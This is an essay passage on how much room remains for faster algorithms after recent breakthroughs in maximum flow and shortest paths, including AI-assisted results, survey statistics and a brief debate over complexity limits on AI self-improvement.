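The November undirected result, which had acknowledged AI help, would be the largest of these gains for large enough n. It would then exceed the product of the two earlier undirected gains, although it would be about equal to that product at n = 2^27. In August, *The sorting barrier for SSSP is broken twice over* listed a bound of about m√(log log n) as a target for future work and suggested starting with undirected graphs. Gholami and Hajiaghayi's bound would beat that target for undirected graphs. It is unknown how much of the gain is due to the AI models.

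The two improvements for directed graphs in autumn 2026 are much smaller. Together they reduce the running-time formula by a factor of 1.5 at n = 2^27, about half the gain of the 2025 algorithm.

These gains are modest compared with those for maximum flow and for shortest paths with negative weights. But shortest-path algorithms for non-negative weights could never be sped up by more than a factor of log n, so small improvements there are weak evidence of what AI systems can do on problems with more room for improvement.

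All-pairs shortest paths has more room for improvement, since the only proven lower bound is order n², the time needed to write the output. Claude's algorithm lowered the exponent of the running time from 3 to 2.9995, which saves only 0.6% at 250,000 vertices. Fineman's 2023 algorithm for shortest paths with negative real weights also brought a small gain, but later papers improved on it greatly within three years.

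## What the gains suggest about headroom in other mature problems

Daniel Spielman helped develop the electrical-flow methods that led to the 2022 flow algorithm, yet he had been inclined to believe that an algorithm that good did not exist. "What else could we do?" he asked in Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Achieve ‘Absurdly Fast’ Algorithm for Network Flow* (2022). The optimism behind that question rests on an argument with four steps:

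1. Maximum flow and shortest paths are important problems, and many researchers studied them for decades.
2. After 2020, researchers still found large gains.
3. So decades of study are only weak evidence that the best known algorithm is close to the best possible.
4. Other long-studied problems may therefore have a lot of headroom too, unless someone has proved a matching lower bound.

Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues argued in *There's plenty of room at the Top* (2020) that as transistors stop shrinking, faster computing will have to come from software, algorithms and chip design. Maximum flow was one of their examples, because better algorithms had sped it up nearly as much since the late 1970s as better hardware had. But they expected the gains to be uneven and to diminish, with the biggest benefits in new kinds of problems.

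### Why long study can miss a better algorithm

According to *Fundamental algorithm gets first improvement in 10 years* (Hardesty, 2010), researchers published new maximum-flow algorithms once or twice a year for decades, then less often as they came to understand the problem better. The almost-linear algorithm came in 2022, even though in 2010 the slowdown could reasonably have been read as a sign that the problem was nearly finished.

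Decades of work had covered some approaches thoroughly and left others almost untouched. Before Chen and colleagues, many researchers tried to solve maximum flow with fewer electrical-flow computations. They got stuck at about m^1.33 steps and began to wonder whether that exponent was a fundamental limit. Chen and colleagues used far more steps, each of which needed very little computation. Valerie King of the University of Victoria told Quanta Magazine that this at first "sounds like regressing". Shang-Hua Teng, who developed the electrical-flow solver with Spielman, called it an audacious step in Communications of the ACM. The 2025 shortest-path algorithm also started from a method that looked worse, Bellman–Ford.

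An old problem may also have had less attention than its age suggests. Rome, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?* that nearly 80% of 118 textbook problems have never had an asymptotic improvement in memory use. But only 14% of the papers that introduced the algorithms analysed memory, so the lack of progress is weak evidence of how much is possible.

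Another explanation, which Robin Hanson suggested on his blog, Overcoming Bias, is that there may always be plenty of decent ideas for better algorithms, and researchers need faster computers to explore them. This may be true of algorithms developed through experiments, but it doesn't fit the flow and shortest-path results well, since most of them came from pencil-and-paper proofs.

Decades without a faster algorithm are weaker evidence that a problem has little headroom when improvements are hard to find. Suppose we start with a 50% chance that a problem has large headroom. If researchers would have a 50% chance per decade of finding an improvement that exists, four decades without one lower the chance of large headroom to 6%. If they would have a 10% chance per decade, it falls only to 40%.

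A late breakthrough is some evidence for the slower rate. The chance that the first improvement arrives in the fifth decade is 6.6% at the slow rate and 3.1% at the fast one, so a breakthrough in that decade favours the slow rate by about two to one. This supports step 3, but only modestly, and the evidence comes from problems that people talk about because they were solved.

### One success among many problems

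Researchers publish improvements and rarely publish failed attempts, so a list of recent breakthroughs will make any field look as if it has a lot of room for improvement. Sherry and Thompson gave a similar warning in 2021. A US presidential advisory council had written that gains from algorithms vastly exceeded gains from processors in many areas, but its only example was linear solvers. Across the 113 problem families Sherry and Thompson surveyed, the rates of improvement differed by orders of magnitude.

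A better starting point is the share of families that improve in a given decade. In *A Metastudy of Algorithm Lower Bounds*, Liu (2021) reported that for the same families, this share peaked at 33% in the 1970s and had fallen to 7% by the 2010s.

Suppose a pessimist expects 2% of families of mature problems to get a large improvement in any decade, and an optimist expects 12%. If we give the two views equal odds, the expected rate is 7%, which matches Liu's figure, although Liu's also counts small improvements.

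Suppose we pick one family in advance and see a large improvement within ten years. This is six times as likely on the optimistic view as on the other (12% against 2%), so the probability of the optimistic view rises from 50% to 6/7, or 86%. The expected rate for another family becomes 0.86 × 12% + 0.14 × 2%, or 10.6%.

We learn much less if we instead hear in the news that some family has improved. With 113 families, the probability of at least one large improvement in a decade is 90% even on the pessimistic view, and such an improvement is almost certain on the optimistic view, so the news barely changes the odds between the two views.

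| What we learn about the decade | Odds of the optimistic view | Expected rate for another family |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 7.0% |
| A family chosen in advance improved | 86% | 10.6% |
| At least one of 113 improved | 53% | 7.3% |
| At least three of 113 improved | 72% | 9.2% |
| Exactly one of 113 improved | almost 0% | 2.0% |
| Exactly seven of 113 improved | 76% | 9.6% |

The last two rows require a full count that includes the failures. A single success among 113 families would be strong evidence for the pessimistic view, although the same success raised the estimate to 10.6% when we had chosen the family in advance.

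The recent results fall somewhere between the second and fourth rows. There were at least three large gains, in maximum flow and in shortest paths with negative integer and negative real weights. They are not a random sample, but nobody had to search through 113 families to find them, since anyone asked in 2019 to name the most heavily studied graph problems would have listed maximum flow and shortest paths. The three gains are not fully independent, because some of the same researchers worked on several of these problems and the problems partly reduce to one another. On these assumptions, an estimate that started at 7% should rise to about 9 or 10%.

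The 7% may understate how often algorithms improve where improvement is possible. According to Liu, 64% of the families already had optimal algorithms, which leaves about 41 that did not. About eight families improved in the 2010s. If all eight were among those 41, up to one in five families with room to improve did so that decade.

A problem family whose algorithms have not improved may still have headroom, so even with a perfect count, the success rate is only a minimum for the share of problems that do. Selection, however, makes the success rate look higher than it is.

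### How much room is left

Aleksander Mądry told Quanta Magazine that the 2022 flow algorithm is "essentially the best possible". Its bound is almost linear, so any future algorithm can remove only a factor of m^(o(1)). The same is true of shortest paths. Both problems had a lot of headroom in 2019, which is the whole claim in step 2, but they have little left. A forecast therefore has to cover other problems and estimate how many still have room for improvement.

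Liu's answer is the main evidence against step 4. Liu finds that 64% of families have optimal algorithms and another 15% have only a "sublinear" gap between the best algorithm and the best lower bound. Liu concludes that more than three-quarters are optimal or close to it, and that the slowdown since the 1970s may be "a triumph in disguise". Only 4 of the 113 families could still move to a better broad class, such as from exponential to polynomial time.

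Three details weaken this conclusion. First, the sublinear category is wide, since it includes any gap that grows more slowly than the input size n. In January 2020, the gap for maximum flow on sparse graphs with small capacities was m^(3/8), which is a factor of 178 at a million edges. Because that gap is sublinear, the flow bound counted as nearly optimal just before it fell by more than a hundredfold.

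Errors in the lower bounds also matter. Liu's appendix lists a quadratic lower bound for maximum flow that depends on the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis. Goldberg and Rao's 1998 algorithm already ran faster than that on sparse graphs, so the entry must be either a mistake or a bound for a harder version of the problem, such as finding flows between many pairs of vertices.

Finally, about 15% of the survey's lower bounds rest on unproven conjectures, including all those from the 2010s. For example, Liu counts the standard quadratic algorithm for sequence alignment (finding the fewest edits that turn one string into another) as optimal under the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that the October 2026 algorithms contradict. Like the diameter bound, this one may well survive, but the evidence for it is weaker than in 2021.

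That leaves about a fifth of the families, roughly 24, with a gap of order n or more. All-pairs shortest paths and strongly polynomial maximum flow, which are outside this count, also have wide gaps. But a gap can also close because someone proves a higher lower bound. Researchers found the fastest method for choosing the order in which to multiply a chain of matrices in the early 1980s, but proved it optimal only in the 1990s. For sequence alignment, the conditional lower bound came 47 years after the algorithm. As far as anyone knows, no faster algorithm exists for either problem.

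In a talk that Gill (2024) summarized in *CCC @ AAAS*, Jayson Lynch of MIT said that about 65% of the surveyed problems have no asymptotic gains left for exact algorithms that do one step at a time. Approximation, parallel processors and quantum computers can get around those limits.

In *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress*, Li, Lynch and colleagues (2026) found that approximation has brought significant asymptotic gains for about 20% of 118 problems. Accepting small errors raises the share of problems with linear-time algorithms from 35% to 43%, but allowing larger errors changes almost nothing further. Approximation also seems to help a minority of problems a great deal and most of them very little.

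### Gains on paper and gains in seconds

The new theorems have so far done little to help companies compute routes faster. The 2025 shortest-path program ran three to four times slower than Dijkstra's algorithm on most large graphs. In 2022, Richard Peng, who helped design the flow algorithm, predicted that pieces of it might be used in practice within a year, but more than four years later nobody has published a complete implementation.

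Sherry and Thompson checked whether this pattern is typical. Only 11% of the papers in their survey gave an exact step count, so they rebuilt the counts from pseudocode for the first and last algorithms in 65% of the families. Counting sort, for example, takes linear time and has four loops, which makes 4n steps. For a million items, including the constants barely changed the size of the improvements. On average, newer algorithms with better growth rates did not have larger constants.

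This reply is only partial, because the algorithms whose steps Sherry and Thompson could not reconstruct are probably the more complicated ones, and they say those may have larger constants. They mention fast matrix multiplication, whose best versions have not been implemented, to their knowledge. Step counts also leave out memory access, which probably accounts for much of the slowdown in the 2025 program.

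Donald Knuth once timed four algorithms for minimum spanning trees, as Gwern Branwen recounts in the essay *Complexity no Bar to AI*. Knuth expected the fastest to be an elegant method that examines much of the data only half as often as the others. It was two to three times slower than Joseph Kruskal's much older algorithm, partly because it used the cache badly but mainly because it had a large constant factor. Richard Lipton calls algorithms "galactic" when they have excellent growth rates but constants too large for practical use.

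The theorem may still matter later, since follow-up papers can lower the crossover size quickly, as they did for negative weights.

Programs can also have room to get faster when the growth rate stays the same. Leiserson and colleagues rewrote a four-line Python matrix multiplication in C, which made it 47 times faster. After they also split the work among processor cores and used the chip's special instructions, it was 62,806 times faster than the original, according to David Mytton's *Paper notes*. That figure compares a careless program with a good one. Dijkstra's algorithm and push–relabel already have well-tuned implementations, so a similar speedup is unlikely there.

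The post-2020 results give almost no support to step 4 when running time is measured in seconds. They concern what algorithms can do as inputs grow without limit, and nobody has yet shown the same room for improvement at the sizes people use.

### Harder problems and vaguer ones

Maximum flow had two advantages that many important problems lack. Researchers already had a polynomial-time algorithm, so the task was to lower an exponent. The answer could also be checked quickly, because a cut whose capacity equals the flow's value proves that the flow is as large as possible.

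An exact polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-hard problem such as the travelling salesman would prove that P = NP, which few researchers expect. The flow and shortest-path results, including the improvement from m^1.375 to m^(1+o(1)), do not make such a proof more likely.

There is still some room below that barrier. Liu treats NP-hard problems with exponential-time algorithms as having tight bounds, but the assumption that P and NP differ rules out only polynomial time. The October 2026 algorithms for 3-SAT take time between polynomial and exponential, as do the algorithms they imply for vertex cover, which Liu lists with an exponential lower bound. At realistic input sizes, though, this headroom is only theoretical.

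In practice, people handle NP-hard problems by accepting approximate solutions. Li and colleagues found that between a quarter and a third of the NP-hard problems in their survey have polynomial-time approximation algorithms. Solving one travelling-salesman instance with 85,900 stops exactly took 136 years of processor time. If the direct trip between two stops is never longer than a detour, a cubic-time method guarantees a tour at most 1.5 times the shortest length, and it can handle 100,000 stops in minutes. For other problems, such as choosing the fewest sets that cover a list of items, probably no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a solution within even a constant factor of the best.

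Branwen considers guarantees less important. By 2007, researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. A lower bound on that length established the margin, though no theorem guaranteed that the method would do as well on every map. This kind of headroom depends on which inputs occur in practice, and worst-case theorems like those for flow neither establish it nor rule it out.

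The debate over the limits of AI depends on the same distinction. The writer Ramez Naam argued that runaway improvement is unlikely because most interesting problems get harder much faster than they grow in size. If the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, a system twice as intelligent as its designers could design one only √2, or about 1.41, times as intelligent as they are, which is about 70% of its own level. Nathan Myhrvold, also quoted in the essay, argued that some mathematical problems will always be hard for computers, so people who work at that boundary need not fear running out of work.

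*Complexity no Bar to AI* disputes nearly every step of this reasoning. A system could easily copy itself instead of designing something weaker, and Naam's model assumes a fixed amount of computing power. Chess and Go are computationally hard in Myhrvold's sense, yet programs beat the best human players at both. Since then, AI systems have produced new mathematics, including Claude's all-pairs shortest-path algorithm.

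Better asymptotic algorithms play a small part in Branwen's case. Branwen lists seven ways around a complexity barrier, roughly from least to most important in practice, and the first is that a believed barrier may be false. The October 2026 refutations fit this ranking, since they overturned famous conjectures but barely changed what anyone can compute. Approximating, changing the problem and working on problems that humans would never attempt are ranked as much more important. The essay also quotes Scott Aaronson, who notes that if P and NP differ, the limit applies to human brains as well as to machines. To outperform people, a machine would only need heuristics that are better than theirs, even if imperfect.

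Li and colleagues draw a more sceptical lesson. A neural network of a fixed size does a limited amount of computation, so it can only approximate on hard problems. They argue that if most textbook problems lack fast approximation algorithms with guarantees, many functions that a network learns will lack them too, and may be less reliable than the algorithms they replace. They explicitly assume that textbook problems are representative of the tasks people give to AI systems. Their argument is about guarantees and Branwen's is about average performance, so both could be right about the same system.

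Nobody can calculate how much room for improvement remains in tasks such as playing chess well or forecasting the weather, because they have no lower bound equivalent to the time needed to read the graph. Sherry and Thompson treat progress on such benchmarks as not strictly comparable, because the tasks lack either a mathematical definition or an answer that anyone can verify as optimal. Whether a chess program is near the limit is an empirical question about chess programs, and a faster flow algorithm provides almost no evidence about it.
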